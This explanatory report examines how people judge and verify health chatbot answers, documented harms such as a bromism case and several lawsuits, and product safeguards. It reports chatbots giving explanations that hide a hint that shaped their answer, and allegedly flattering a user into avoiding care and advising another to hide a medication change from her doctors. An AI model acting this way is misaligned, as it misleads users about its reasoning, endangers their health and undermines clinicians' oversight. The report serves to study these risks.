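People can distrust chatbots in general and still believe a particular answer. Someone who thinks a third of chatbot answers are wrong should still think an answer has a two-in-three chance of being right if nothing about it looks odd. That may be enough for her to act on it, especially if she has nobody else to ask. This could be why only 5% of the health users Kikuchi and colleagues surveyed called chatbots unhelpful, although many users in other polls say they distrust them.

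The content of an answer can matter as much as its apparent author. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) randomly assigned 1,502 US adults to be told that advice came from a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. They also varied whether the advice matched common expectations. For a patient with chest discomfort, the expected advice was to seek emergency care. The unexpected advice was to treat acid reflux, because the details of the case made a heart attack unlikely. The researchers considered both kinds of advice accurate.

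| Average rating | Credibility (out of 5) | Patient should follow it (out of 4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 |
| AI nurse | 3.13 | 3.20 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 |
| Expected advice | 3.46 | 3.40 |
| Unexpected advice | 3.12 | 3.12 |

The source and the content of the advice affected its credibility about equally, but the content mattered nearly twice as much as the source in judging whether the patient should follow it. Unexpected advice also lost more points when the question was about chest pain (0.48) than when it was about diet and cholesterol (0.20).

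It is sensible to doubt someone who says that chest pain is only reflux, because a missed heart attack can be fatal. But people who judge advice by whether it fits their expectations tend to accept errors that sound right. If the woman on the statin already blames the drug, she will find a chatbot that wrongly agrees with her more credible than one that correctly disagrees.

### Why suspicion removes few errors

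Rejecting more answers helps only if the rejected ones are more often wrong. Let *w* be the share of answers that are wrong, *a* the share of wrong answers that a reader rejects, and *b* the share of right answers that she rejects. The error rate among the answers she accepts is then

w(1 − a) / [w(1 − a) + (1 − w)(1 − b)]

Suppose a patient reads 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and rejects 30% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. She accepts 7 wrong answers and 72 right ones, so about 9% of the answers she accepts are wrong, compared with 10% if she had accepted them all. Of the 21 answers she rejects, 18 are correct.

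If she were more suspicious but no better at noticing errors, and rejected 40% of both right and wrong answers, she would accept 60 answers, 6 of them wrong. Her error rate would still be 10%, and she would have rejected 36 correct answers. A reader who rejected 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones would reduce the error rate to about 2%.

The participants in Shekar and colleagues' study were closer to the first reader than to the last. They rejected 13% of the inaccurate AI answers and 5% of the accurate ones. At those rates, if 44 of every 100 answers were inaccurate, participants would accept about 91, of which about 38 (42%) would be inaccurate.

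### Agreement, voice and confident wording

A patient often has her own theory before she asks a chatbot, and she is strongly affected by whether it agrees with her. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues had 81 people each read eight short cases, pick one of three diagnoses for each case and rate their confidence. Participants then heard a scripted recommendation, supposedly from an AI, and chose again. The recommendation agreed with their first choice in four cases and contradicted it in the other four, whatever they had picked.

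When the AI contradicted them, people changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time. When it agreed, they almost never changed it, and their confidence rose by about one point on a seven-point scale. The AI's responses were scripted without regard to which diagnosis was right, so neither agreement nor contradiction was evidence, but people treated them as if they were. A chatbot that tends to agree with its users would raise their confidence in the same way.

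Röthlingshöfer and colleagues played participants half of the recommendations in a warm, human-like voice with breaths and hesitations, and half in a flat, machine-like one. Participants rated the human-like voice as more trustworthy, but the type of voice made no measurable difference to their choices or their confidence. The sample was mostly under 35 and came largely from the researchers' acquaintances. Both voices also sounded fairly artificial, so a more convincing one might have had an effect. The researchers cite an earlier experiment by Dubiel and colleagues in which the quality of a synthetic voice did influence people's choices.

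They also cite work by Kirkland and colleagues showing that pauses and speaking speed affect how confident a speaker seems. But confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, since the chatbots in the psychiatric study were highly confident even about the emergencies they missed.

Asking the chatbot to explain its reasoning has a similar weakness, because the explanation may leave out what determined the answer. Afolabi and colleagues added a false hint, such as "The correct answer is option B", to 100 exam questions. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude chose the hinted answer in 74% to 85% of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. A patient who suggests a cause in her question may therefore get a medical-sounding argument for it, with no mention that her suggestion influenced the answer.

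### How many people check

In the Merck Manuals survey, 90% of the people who use AI for medical information said they check it. The most common methods were talking to a health professional (41%), comparing the answer with other websites or AI tools (39%), checking the sources in the answer (37%) and using medical databases (32%). In a survey by Rock Health, an investment and research firm, 81% of users took some action after an AI answer, according to eMarketer's *Consumer use of AI for health questions doubles*. Of those, 42% searched for more information to verify the answer and 40% consulted a healthcare provider, or roughly a third of all users in each case.

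Merck Manuals publishes a medical reference work and runs its own AI search tool, so it has an interest in promoting verification. People may also exaggerate how often they check answers, since checking sounds responsible. Observed behaviour looks different, with click rates on cited sources of only about 1% for AI Overviews and 12% for ChatGPT.

The surveys and the observations can both be right, because they count different things. A survey asks whether a person checks, and a click rate measures how often. If someone asks one question a week and has a 5% chance of checking each answer, the chance that she checks at least once in a year is

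1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%

Someone who checks only one answer in 20 could honestly say that she checks. People also check in ways that click counts don't record, such as phoning a pharmacist, and they may well reserve their checks for the answers that matter most. We therefore can't infer from the 90% figure how likely any one answer is to be checked, or whether the check would find an error.

### Searching the web

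Searching online can make people more likely to believe a false claim, even though it is common advice for anyone who doubts one. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments on news articles, and professional fact-checkers decided which articles were false. In the first experiment, they encouraged a random half of about 3,000 Americans to search online before judging the articles. Searching raised the chance that a person called a false article true by 5.7 percentage points, a relative increase of 19%.

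In the second experiment, people judged whether an article was true, searched, and then judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false or misleading, 17.6% changed their verdict to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed to false. The effect was about as large several months after publication, when fact-checks had had time to appear, and in a separate experiment on articles about COVID-19.

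The likely reason is that some searches lead to what researchers call a data void, a subject on which reliable sources have published little. A false story often contains distinctive phrases, and a reader who searches for them finds other sites repeating the story. In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded people's search results, and those who saw lower-quality results were more likely to believe the false articles.

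These were popular news stories, not medical advice, and even the COVID-19 articles included political and economic claims. Reliable pages about statins are easy to find, so the woman with aching legs is unlikely to encounter a data void. Someone checking a chatbot's claim about an obscure supplement or a private stem-cell clinic is at more risk, because the sellers may have written most of the pages about it.

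Searching did help in a smaller study of a health topic, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, in which 104 people rated the credibility of misleading videos' content at 2.2 out of 5 before searching online and 1.9 afterwards. But the participants were already sceptical, and health agencies had covered COVID-19 heavily. In Levine and Mehrotra's experiment on symptoms, searching slightly improved diagnosis but didn't improve triage. Searching seems most useful for checking a specific claim on a well-covered subject, particularly if the patient goes straight to a source she already has reason to trust instead of pasting the chatbot's phrases into a search engine.

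### Asking a second chatbot

The value of a second chatbot depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first. If two chatbots are each wrong 10% of the time on a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time and both are right 81% of the time. When they agree, they are wrong in 1 case out of 82, or about 1.2%. If the second is instead wrong in half of the cases where the first is wrong, both are wrong 5% of the time and both are right 85% of the time. When they agree, they are then wrong in 5 cases out of 90, or about 5.6%.

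Different models probably make some of the same mistakes, because developers train them on much of the same text. In Hua and colleagues' test, all three models began with advice for a muscle strain when the patient might have had a blood clot, so a patient who consulted a second model would have met the same mistake.

A second model can still find many errors. In Cecil and Freedman's study, GPT-5 flagged about 75% of the errors that the medical experts confirmed (530 of 703), and the experts agreed with about 90% of its objections. The 75% overstates the share of errors GPT-5 caught, because its objections helped select the sections the experts reviewed, and the count could include an error that everyone missed only if the researchers had deliberately induced it. GPT-5 also missed errors that human readers caught.

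Those were mostly errors in what an answer said. A second chatbot is less likely to find what an answer left out. The models that DeLucia and colleagues tested could barely detect omissions. A patient will probably get more from a second chatbot by giving it her symptoms and medicines than by pasting in the first answer and asking what is missing. She can then compare the first answer with one that doesn't start from the same chatbot's assumptions.

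Disagreement between chatbots is a useful warning, but it leaves the patient to decide which one is right. One caregiver on a Chinese lymphoma forum had asked two chatbots, Doubao and DeepSeek, whether to continue a treatment after a troubling side effect. The chatbots gave conflicting advice, and comparing more answers only left the caregiver with more to reconcile.

### Asking other patients

That caregiver's post comes from *Catch the Patient, Not the AI* (He, 2026), a study of 337 discussions on the forum in which someone mentioned AI. Members usually responded to the person's medical question or distress, but in 73% of discussions they said nothing about the AI or its answer. The figure was 71% even when the person wanted help weighing conflicting sources. The study used Claude to code the discussions and only one person reviewed its output, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but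 the pattern is very strong.

Members did correct one clear error. A caregiver asked whether an expensive lymphoma drug had become reimbursable, and later said the information came from a chatbot. One member searched for news of the change and found none, and another confirmed that patients still paid the full price.

Other patients can also be wrong about the chatbot. In one case, an AI's interpretation of a very low laboratory value frightened a patient, and a member tried to reassure them by suggesting that the AI had misread the report. But when He looked at the uploaded image, the value was abnormal enough to cause concern. The reply may have calmed the patient, but the AI apparently hadn't made the error.

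Experienced patients sometimes know more about their own disease than a general chatbot or even a doctor in another field. One patient forum member's doctor had advised against a treatment that an AI strongly recommended. Other members explained that the treatment came in two forms, and that only one was risky for people with weak immune systems. The member later saw other doctors, who acted in line with what the AI and the forum members had said. This help depends on finding people who have dealt with the same problem, and forums also attract advertisers. One researcher excluded 45 forum discussions from his study because one promotional account kept recommending the same two AI tools in them.

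### Asking a clinician

According to Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues (2026) in *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, Americans consider healthcare providers more accurate than other sources of health information. They have good reason to, because a doctor or pharmacist can ask about what the patient left out, look at her record and notice what the answer omits. Other ways of checking an answer do these things badly or not at all.

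Clinicians don't always agree, however. In Cecil and Freedman's study, when two medical experts reviewed the same disputed section, they agreed 81% of the time on whether it contained an error. These were hard cases, so agreement should be higher on ordinary questions. Knowing that an answer came from AI may also affect a doctor's judgement. Shekar and colleagues found that physicians who knew which answers were AI-generated rated them as less accurate and complete than doctors' answers, while physicians who didn't know saw no significant difference. This is weak evidence, because the two groups were made up of different physicians and had only three and six members.

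Some patients also hide their use of AI. One member of the lymphoma forum warned others never to confront their doctors with AI answers. A patient can avoid the confrontation by asking about the problem rather than about the chatbot's answer. For example, a pharmacist can answer "Could my new antibiotic be affecting my statin?" without having to defend anyone's advice or criticise a chatbot's.

### When people catch errors

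The lay people who caught errors mostly had something specific to compare the answer with. The forum members who corrected the claim about reimbursement could look up the policy or recall what they had paid. The Oxford participant who corrected Llama 3 about kidney stones had the full list of symptoms on the screen.

Patients can therefore check a claim most easily when it is specific and one authoritative source can settle it, such as the maximum dose on a leaflet, or when it concerns something they know first-hand. A patient can tell immediately that a chatbot has her age wrong, has assumed that she takes a drug she stopped last year, or has misread a number on her lab report. A prognosis, a choice between treatments or advice to wait and see is much harder to check, because it depends on judgement and no single source will confirm it. Omissions are harder still, because the woman on the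 statin would have to think of the antibiotic herself.

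## What is known about harm and benefit

A patient who relies on a wrong answer may see a doctor too late, make a harmful change to her treatment or diet, seek care she doesn't need, or worry needlessly. Researchers don't have a reliable rate for any of these harms among chatbot users. They have case reports, lawsuits, surveys, and trials like the Oxford one, which measured decisions about hypothetical illnesses. The evidence for benefits has similar gaps.

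### The bromide case

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes the best-documented injury, which followed a change of diet. A 60-year-old man with no history of mental illness came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, so the hospital held him involuntarily and gave him an antipsychotic.

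The man's blood test seemed to show far too much chloride, but bromide can register as chloride on the hospital's test. A more specific test found 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the top of the normal range. He had bromism, or bromide poisoning, which was common in the early 20th century, when many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide.

As he improved, he said he had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) and was surprised to find advice only about cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition in college and decided to try removing the chloride instead. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. He recovered during a three-week hospital stay and was still well two weeks later.

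The poisoning is certain, but ChatGPT's part in it is known only from the patient's account. His doctors never saw the conversation, so they don't know what he asked or whether the reply contained a warning. They suspect that what he read about replacing chloride with bromide concerned other uses, such as cleaning. If so, the statement may have been true, and the mistake was applying it to food.

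Eichenberger and colleagues also asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, and its reply included bromide. The reply included a note that context matters, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. This makes the patient's story more plausible, although he may have used a different model. Live Science asked OpenAI about the case for its article *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, and a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms of use, under which people should not treat its output as a substitute for professional advice.

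### The Winters lawsuit

The most detailed allegation of delayed care is in Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), filed in San Francisco on 22 July for Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor. The account below is his side, and no court has yet ruled on whether it is true.

Winters began using GPT-4o in June 2024. He says doctors had largely dismissed his symptoms for the previous two years. That October, when he asked about numbness in his thigh, ChatGPT advised him to consult a healthcare provider. By March 2025 it was giving him supplement doses and a timetable for taking them. His lawyers say disclaimers like the one in October became rarer and then disappeared.

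On 8 June 2025 he became so dizzy he had to abandon a sermon. Paramedics examined him and said he appeared stable. ChatGPT attributed the dizziness to dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and assured him he was right to stay in his recliner. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to the hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave". On 13 July, hours after ChatGPT had told him tenderness in his groin was not dangerous, he collapsed with a massive pulmonary embolism, and doctors found blood clots in both lungs.

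The quoted messages and the diagnosis should be fairly easy to verify from chat logs and hospital records, but it will be harder to show what ChatGPT's advice caused. According to the complaint, Winters's doctors concluded that the embolism had developed because he moved too little, which supports his claim that the advice to rest harmed him. But they also thought that smaller clots might have caused his earlier symptoms. In that case, some clots had formed before he started resting in the recliner, and much of the harm may have come from the delay in finding them.

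It is also unclear what he would have done without ChatGPT, since the paramedics' assessment may have reassured him too. But people around him were urging him to see a doctor, and ChatGPT allegedly gave him reasons not to. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals. The court is handling the suit together with others against the company, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*.

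Two other suits concern drugs. In May 2026, the family of Samuel Nelson, a college student, alleged that ChatGPT had recommended combining Xanax and kratom on the day of his fatal overdose, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). In October, the parents of Bowen Wan, a software engineer with epilepsy who died in February, alleged that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for coming off her anti-seizure medicine, Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports. They say she cut her daily dose of lamotrigine from 400 mg to zero, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026). They also say ChatGPT advised her to hide the change from her doctors, the people most likely to have stopped it. These claims are also untested, and people with epilepsy sometimes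 die suddenly even when they take their medicine as prescribed.

### What users do after an answer

Surveys can measure how often people act on chatbot answers, but not whether they were right to. In Rock Health's December 2025 survey of about 8,000 US adults, 32% had used a chatbot for health information, and some of these users reported adjusting their medication afterwards. eMarketer gives their share as 18% of the 81% who took some action, or about 15% of all health users, while Fierce Healthcare's *AI chatbot use for health information up 16% from 2024* gives it as 18% of all health users. On either reading, about one US adult in 20 reported adjusting a medicine after using a chatbot.

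That is a lot of people, but the figure covers all medication changes, whether or not they were harmful. It would include someone who stopped a blood thinner because a chatbot said it was unnecessary, and someone who went back to taking a tablet they had forgotten. Some of these people probably asked a professional before making the change, since 40% consulted one after using a chatbot. To use the figure as evidence of harm, researchers would need to know which drug each person changed, what the chatbot had advised and whether a prescriber agreed.

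The closest survey evidence on delayed care comes from *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll of 1,343 US adults conducted in February and March by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Among adults who had asked AI about their physical health, 42% had not followed up with a professional. Among those who had asked about their mental health, 58% had not. The people who did not follow up make up about 12% and 9% of all adults, respectively. Many of them may have had a cold or a question about vitamins and sensibly decided not to follow up, but the poll can't separate them from people who needed a doctor.

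AI doesn't seem to have replaced doctors for most people. Swenson and Sanders cite KFF figures in which about eight in ten adults had sought health information from a professional in the past year and about three in ten from AI. However, up to about two in ten adults could still have used AI and no professional. The figures also can't show whether using a chatbot delayed anyone's visit to a doctor.

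The evidence on needless care is even less direct. Tests have repeatedly found that chatbots send people with minor problems to a doctor, and 22% in the Rock Health survey made or changed an appointment. Nobody has checked how many of those appointments were necessary. By contrast, Swenson and Sanders describe Rakesia Wilson, an assistant principal in Alabama who sometimes works 70 hours a week and uses chatbots to decide whether a problem justifies taking time off to see a doctor. Skipping a visit on a chatbot's advice saves her a wasted trip if the advice is right, but delays her care if it is wrong.

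The best measurements of the effect on anxiety still come from studies of web searching, which on average left people about as anxious as before. A chatbot could calm a worried person by explaining why a brain tumour is unlikely, or make the worry worse by answering the same question every night. The frightened patient on the lymphoma forum shows that a chatbot's reading of a lab result can cause distress, but one case can't show how often this happens or how often the fear is justified.

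### Why cases can't give a rate

To turn cases into a rate, researchers need a denominator, which is the number of people who could have been harmed in the same way. For the bromide case, this might be everyone who asked a chatbot about replacing salt. They also need to know how many injuries never come to light:

known cases = users × rate of harm × share of harms that become known

Suppose 300 million people ask a chatbot about health and ten serious injuries become known. If one injury in ten becomes known, there were 100 injuries, or one for every 3 million users. If one in 100,000 becomes known, there were a million, or one for every 300 users. Ten known cases are consistent with either rate, although the second is 10,000 times the first.

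Probably only a small share of harmful cases becomes known. The man with bromism at first told doctors that he took no medicines or supplements, and he mentioned ChatGPT only once his mind had cleared. If he hadn't mentioned it, his doctors would have recorded a poisoning with no link to a chatbot. To become known, a case also has to interest a journal, a journalist or a lawyer, so dramatic injuries are much more likely to be reported than a month of untreated high blood pressure.

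Even a complete count of injured users would need a comparison group. Suppose one adult in 2,000 has a pulmonary embolism in a given year. Among 300 million weekly users, about 2,900 would then have one in any given week even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. The harm or benefit due to the chatbot is the difference

injured users / all users − injured non-users / all comparable non-users

A negative result would mean the chatbot prevented more injuries than it caused. Finding comparable groups is difficult because people who ask about chest pain are more likely to have a heart problem than people who don't.

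Researchers could use three kinds of data, none of which is sufficient alone. Incident databases record what can go wrong. The AI Incident Database lists the bromide case, and the OECD runs a similar monitor. One OECD entry, *Student Sues OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Triggers Psychosis* (2026), is an AI-generated summary of a news article about a lawsuit. These databases can alert doctors and developers to a new kind of failure, but their totals depend on what journalists cover.

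Developers' logs record exactly what the chatbot replied and how many people asked each kind of question, which is the denominator needed to calculate rates of harm or benefit. A log would have shown what ChatGPT told the man with bromism. But logs usually end when the user closes the app, so they rarely show whether someone took the drug or saw a doctor.

Pu and colleagues cite the Winters suit as an example of what an outside audit can't recreate, because ChatGPT allegedly adapted its answers to the user's religion after long use. Most accuracy tests use one message or one short conversation, so they would also miss a chatbot becoming less cautious over several months.

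If users agreed to have their chats linked to their health records, researchers could compare outcomes such as prescriptions, hospital admissions and deaths among people who received different advice about similar symptoms. Many users might refuse, because in KFF's poll 77% of adults were concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools, as were 65% of those who had already shared some.

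Such a study would also have to be large. If researchers follow *n* users and none has a serious injury, the highest rate compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take at least 30,000 users with no serious injuries. The Oxford trial and the SymptomAI study were both smaller, and neither was designed to count injuries.

### Evidence of benefit

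Accounts of chatbots helping people also don't show how many people used chatbots for medical advice in total. Someone who recovers after following a chatbot's advice might have recovered without it, and developers have as much reason to publicise recoveries as lawyers have to publicise injuries.

Patients who use chatbots may come to appointments better prepared. Most recent users in the late-2025 West Health–Gallup poll had used AI for research before or after seeing a doctor, according to Swenson and Sanders. They also quote Bobby Mukkamala, the president of the American Medical Association, who says he loves it when patients arrive with "more evolved questions" after using AI. This is one doctor's impression, and better questions may not lead to better treatment. The PreA trial measured a chatbot's effect on consultations, but that chatbot was built to take a patient's history and may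 help more than a general one.

In KFF's poll, 41% of people who used chatbots for health information, or 13% of all adults, had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes to get an explanation or advice. As with simplified texts, few studies have measured whether patients understand that information better afterwards.

The evidence that chatbots catch errors in medical care consists largely of individual stories. In one, the lymphoma forum member's later doctors acted in line with a chatbot rather than with the first doctor. The chatbot may have caught an error, but only a count that included false alarms could show whether such warnings are generally useful. Suppose 1,000 patients ask a chatbot to check their treatment plans, and 20 of the plans contain a serious error. If the chatbot flags 15 of those 20 plans but also 10% of the 980 sound ones, it raises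 113 alarms, of which 98 are false. The alarms could still be worthwhile if patients take them to a pharmacist, who can dismiss most of them in a few minutes, but they could do more harm than good if patients stop their treatment.

Access may be the largest benefit for people with no doctor to ask. KFF asked people who use AI for health questions about their major reasons for doing so.

| Major reason for using AI | All health users | Users under 30 | Users with incomes under $40,000 |
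| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Could not afford to see a professional | 19% | 29% | 32% |
| Had no regular doctor or could not get an appointment | 18% | 38% | 25% |

The 19% who couldn't afford care are about 6% of all US adults. In the West Health–Gallup poll, about three in ten recent users said they didn't want to pay for a doctor's visit, and about four in ten wanted help outside normal business hours. Roughly two in ten had previously felt ignored or dismissed by a provider. The two cost figures differ partly because people who don't want to pay for a visit include some who could afford one.

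For these users, the alternative to a chatbot is often a search engine or nothing. Even the worst system in the NOHARM test was safer than no advice, but doctors had described the problems in those cases. The Oxford participants had to describe the problem themselves, and they did no better with a chatbot than with their usual sources. So a chatbot clearly gives people without a doctor more information, but it's much less certain that it leads them to better decisions. It also can't examine anyone, order a blood test or write a prescription.

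### Who gains and who is most exposed

College graduates use chatbots for health about twice as much as people with a high-school education or less (44% compared with 23% in Pew's survey). It doesn't follow that graduates bear the greatest risk. The number of people harmed in a group depends on both use and risk:

people harmed = people in the group × share who use chatbots × risk per user

Users with less education may be at higher risk of harm than graduates because they may find it harder to spot a mistake or get a second opinion. If 1% of graduate users and 3% of less educated users were harmed, the totals would be 4.4 per 1,000 graduates and 6.9 per 1,000 less educated people, including people who don't use chatbots. The less educated group would have more people harmed whenever its risk per user was more than 1.9 times that of graduates. No study has measured these risks, so it is unknown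 which group has more people harmed.

Income probably matters in a similar way. People with lower incomes use chatbots for health less often, but those who do are more likely to do so because they can't afford a professional. If the woman with aching legs has a doctor, someone else may notice the antibiotic at a routine visit. A woman who asked the chatbot because she couldn't pay for that visit may have no later chance to catch a mistake, so she has more to gain or lose from the chatbot's answer.

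KFF found that 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health information, compared with 14% of insured adults. Such use was also more common among adults under 30 than among those aged 50 and over (28% compared with 8%), and younger users were less likely to follow up with a professional. A missed follow-up is usually less dangerous for young people because they have fewer heart attacks and take fewer medications, but it can still be dangerous in a mental health crisis.

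Education and contact with professionals don't rule out serious harm. The man with bromism had studied nutrition, and Winters has two master's degrees and a wife who is a registered nurse. Studying nutrition may even have made the bromide experiment seem reasonable to the first man, since someone who had never thought about chloride would have had no reason to replace it.

Reading level also affects who benefits. In Pu and colleagues' test, a rough measure of reading level put answers from GPT-5.3, then ChatGPT's default model, at about grade 8, and answers from GPT-5.4, which only paying subscribers could use, at nearly grade 12. Patients can ask for simpler wording or another language, but there is little evidence on how safely people use chatbots in languages other than English. KFF interviewed people only in English and Spanish, so its figures don't cover adults who speak neither language.

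## Protections that can be built into the product

People with no doctor to catch a chatbot's mistakes depend most on its design. Developers can add protections at every stage of a consultation. A good protection prevents a specific kind of failure, works when lay people use it, and doesn't leave the hard part to the patient. Few have been shown to do all three.

### Disclaimers

The easiest protection to add is a sentence telling users that the chatbot isn't a doctor, but chatbots' answers now rarely include one. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. The questions were split evenly among symptoms, emergencies, medicines, mental health and test results. A reply counted as having a disclaimer only if it said outright that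 the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so a suggestion to see a doctor wasn't enough.

By that definition, the share of replies with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its replies about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medicines. So even in 2022, the woman with the statin would almost certainly not have seen a disclaimer.

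A similar claim about medical images, that disclaimers fell from 19.6% to 1.05%, looks wrong. The paper's own results for individual 2025 models average about 10%, mainly because Gemini 2.0 Flash still included a disclaimer with 68.8% of chest X-rays.

Sharma and colleagues used the API, so they didn't count the notices that apps always show below the conversation. *But it sounded confident* cites other studies in which 70% to 100% of chatbot replies had disclaimers. Those rates may be higher because the studies accepted looser wording.

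The decline in disclaimers matters only if they work, and the experiments give little sign that they do. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 US adults to see either the usual one-line notice or a series of cards, each explaining one risk of LLMs with an example conversation. Participants had to wait five seconds before moving on from each card. The cards lowered average trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5, and cards about health lowered it more than general ones. Explaining how LLMs produce errors made no clear difference.

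The cards didn't make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot (3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.97 for the notice). People who knew more about AI gained some confidence, but those who least enjoyed analytical thinking lost some. The participants never had to tell a right answer from a wrong one, so the lower trust could mean they would reject more good advice as well as more bad. Few products could make users read a set of cards before every question.

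Ordinary disclaimers have done no better. In *But it sounded confident*, 115 people read 15 short chatbot replies, seven of which had a disclaimer. The share who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% for the replies with disclaimers, and reached about 88% for two without. The replies also differed in subject and accuracy, so the study can't isolate the disclaimer's effect, but that effect was evidently not large. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) found that moving a disclaimer or putting it in bold made no significant difference to its influence, and that people trusted medical text more than financial text.

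Users can even see a disclaimer as a sign of quality. One participant in *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, a study of voice assistants, liked the disclaimer because "real companies always have a disclaimer". Others took it as a reminder not to follow the advice automatically.

A general disclaimer is weak mainly because it applies equally to every answer, so it can't help a patient decide which one to doubt. OpenAI still asks users of its health feature to "verify important information", but leaves them to work out what is important and how to verify it. A warning tied to the case is more useful. For example, "Don't rely on this if you have started another medicine in the past month" would at least prompt the woman to check her antibiotic.

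### Interviewing the patient first

A model that asks questions before giving advice can recover facts the patient left out of the first message. In Google's SymptomAI study, interviews led by the model produced more accurate diagnoses than chats led by the user.

A smaller study tested this kind of interview in a clinic. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients in Boston chatted with Google's AMIE system up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. AMIE keeps a running summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses and a list of missing information, and uses these to choose the next question. Before it offers any diagnosis, it summarises what it has gathered and invites corrections. Reading "you take a statin and no other medicines" in that summary would give the woman with aching legs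 a good chance to remember the antibiotic.

AMIE's list included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who went on to their appointments, and its first suggestion was right for 55. Doctors had access to the list before making their own diagnosis, which may have raised the agreement. But the list also remained accurate for the 46 patients whose diagnosis was based on a test such as a scan or blood work.

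A doctor watched all 100 chats live and never had to stop one for safety, but the true rate of chats needing a stop could still be as high as about 3%. The supervising doctor stepped in with a remark three times, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to clarify when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE for placing a patient's past surgery in the future. The patients were also at lower risk than the general public, because clinic staff had already judged that they didn't need emergency care and all of them had an appointment. The study excluded pregnancy and mental health, and had no comparison group.

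An interview still fails if the model doesn't ask the right question. Hua and colleagues found that a short instruction stopped models from giving advice before asking anything, but didn't make them more likely to discover the vomiting patient's diabetes. In 10 of 12 conversations with the instruction, the model also wrote a short summary that the patient could read out to a clinician, which it never did without the instruction. The researchers didn't test how useful the summaries were, but a summary could help someone who finds it hard to explain a problem over the phone.

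Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn (2026), in *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, tried a simpler version. They gave two models a message from an imaginary 23-year-old woman who may be pregnant and takes "acne capsules", and asked what else the models would need to know. GPT-4o's questions covered details of the acne medicine, which are crucial because isotretinoin, a common acne drug, can cause severe birth defects. Questions from OpenBioLLM-70B, a model built for medicine, covered a missed period and contraception but not the capsules. This was one case, but it suggests that medical specialisation doesn't guarantee good questions.

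### Fixed rules for danger signs

Developers can also add rules that run outside the model. If a message mentions chest pain and breathlessness, for example, the product shows an instruction to call an ambulance, whatever the model would have written. Such a rule gives the same result every time. ChatGPT Health's crisis banner, by contrast, appeared for a patient who had thought about an overdose, but not when the message also included normal blood results. A rule that responded to any mention of an overdose would have shown the banner both times.

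However, a rule works only if the patient reports the danger sign in words the rule matches. The Oxford participant who wrote of "a terrible headache" didn't mention that it had started suddenly, so a rule for sudden headaches would not have flagged it. A broader rule would flag that person, but it would also flag many people with ordinary headaches.

The number of false alarms can be very large because emergencies are rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 health conversations involve a real emergency, and a set of rules catches 90 of them but also responds to 2% of the others. It then raises

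90 + 0.02 × 99,900 = 2,088 alarms

of which 1,998 are false, or about 22 for every real emergency. Some of those people would make a needless trip to hospital, and others would learn to ignore the warning. Older symptom checkers had the same problem with minor complaints.

A better design uses the rule to trigger a question instead of an alarm. If a patient mentions a bad headache, the chatbot could ask, "Did it reach its worst within a minute or so?" and tell them to get emergency care only if they say yes. This would prevent many false alarms, though a very ill patient might never answer.

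The patient must also be willing to seek emergency care. *But it sounded confident* included a reply to a person with chest pain that warned of a possible heart attack and advised calling emergency services immediately. Of the 115 participants, 79% agreed that the advice was accurate, but 12% disagreed. People with real chest pain might respond differently, and no trial has tested such rules in a general chatbot.

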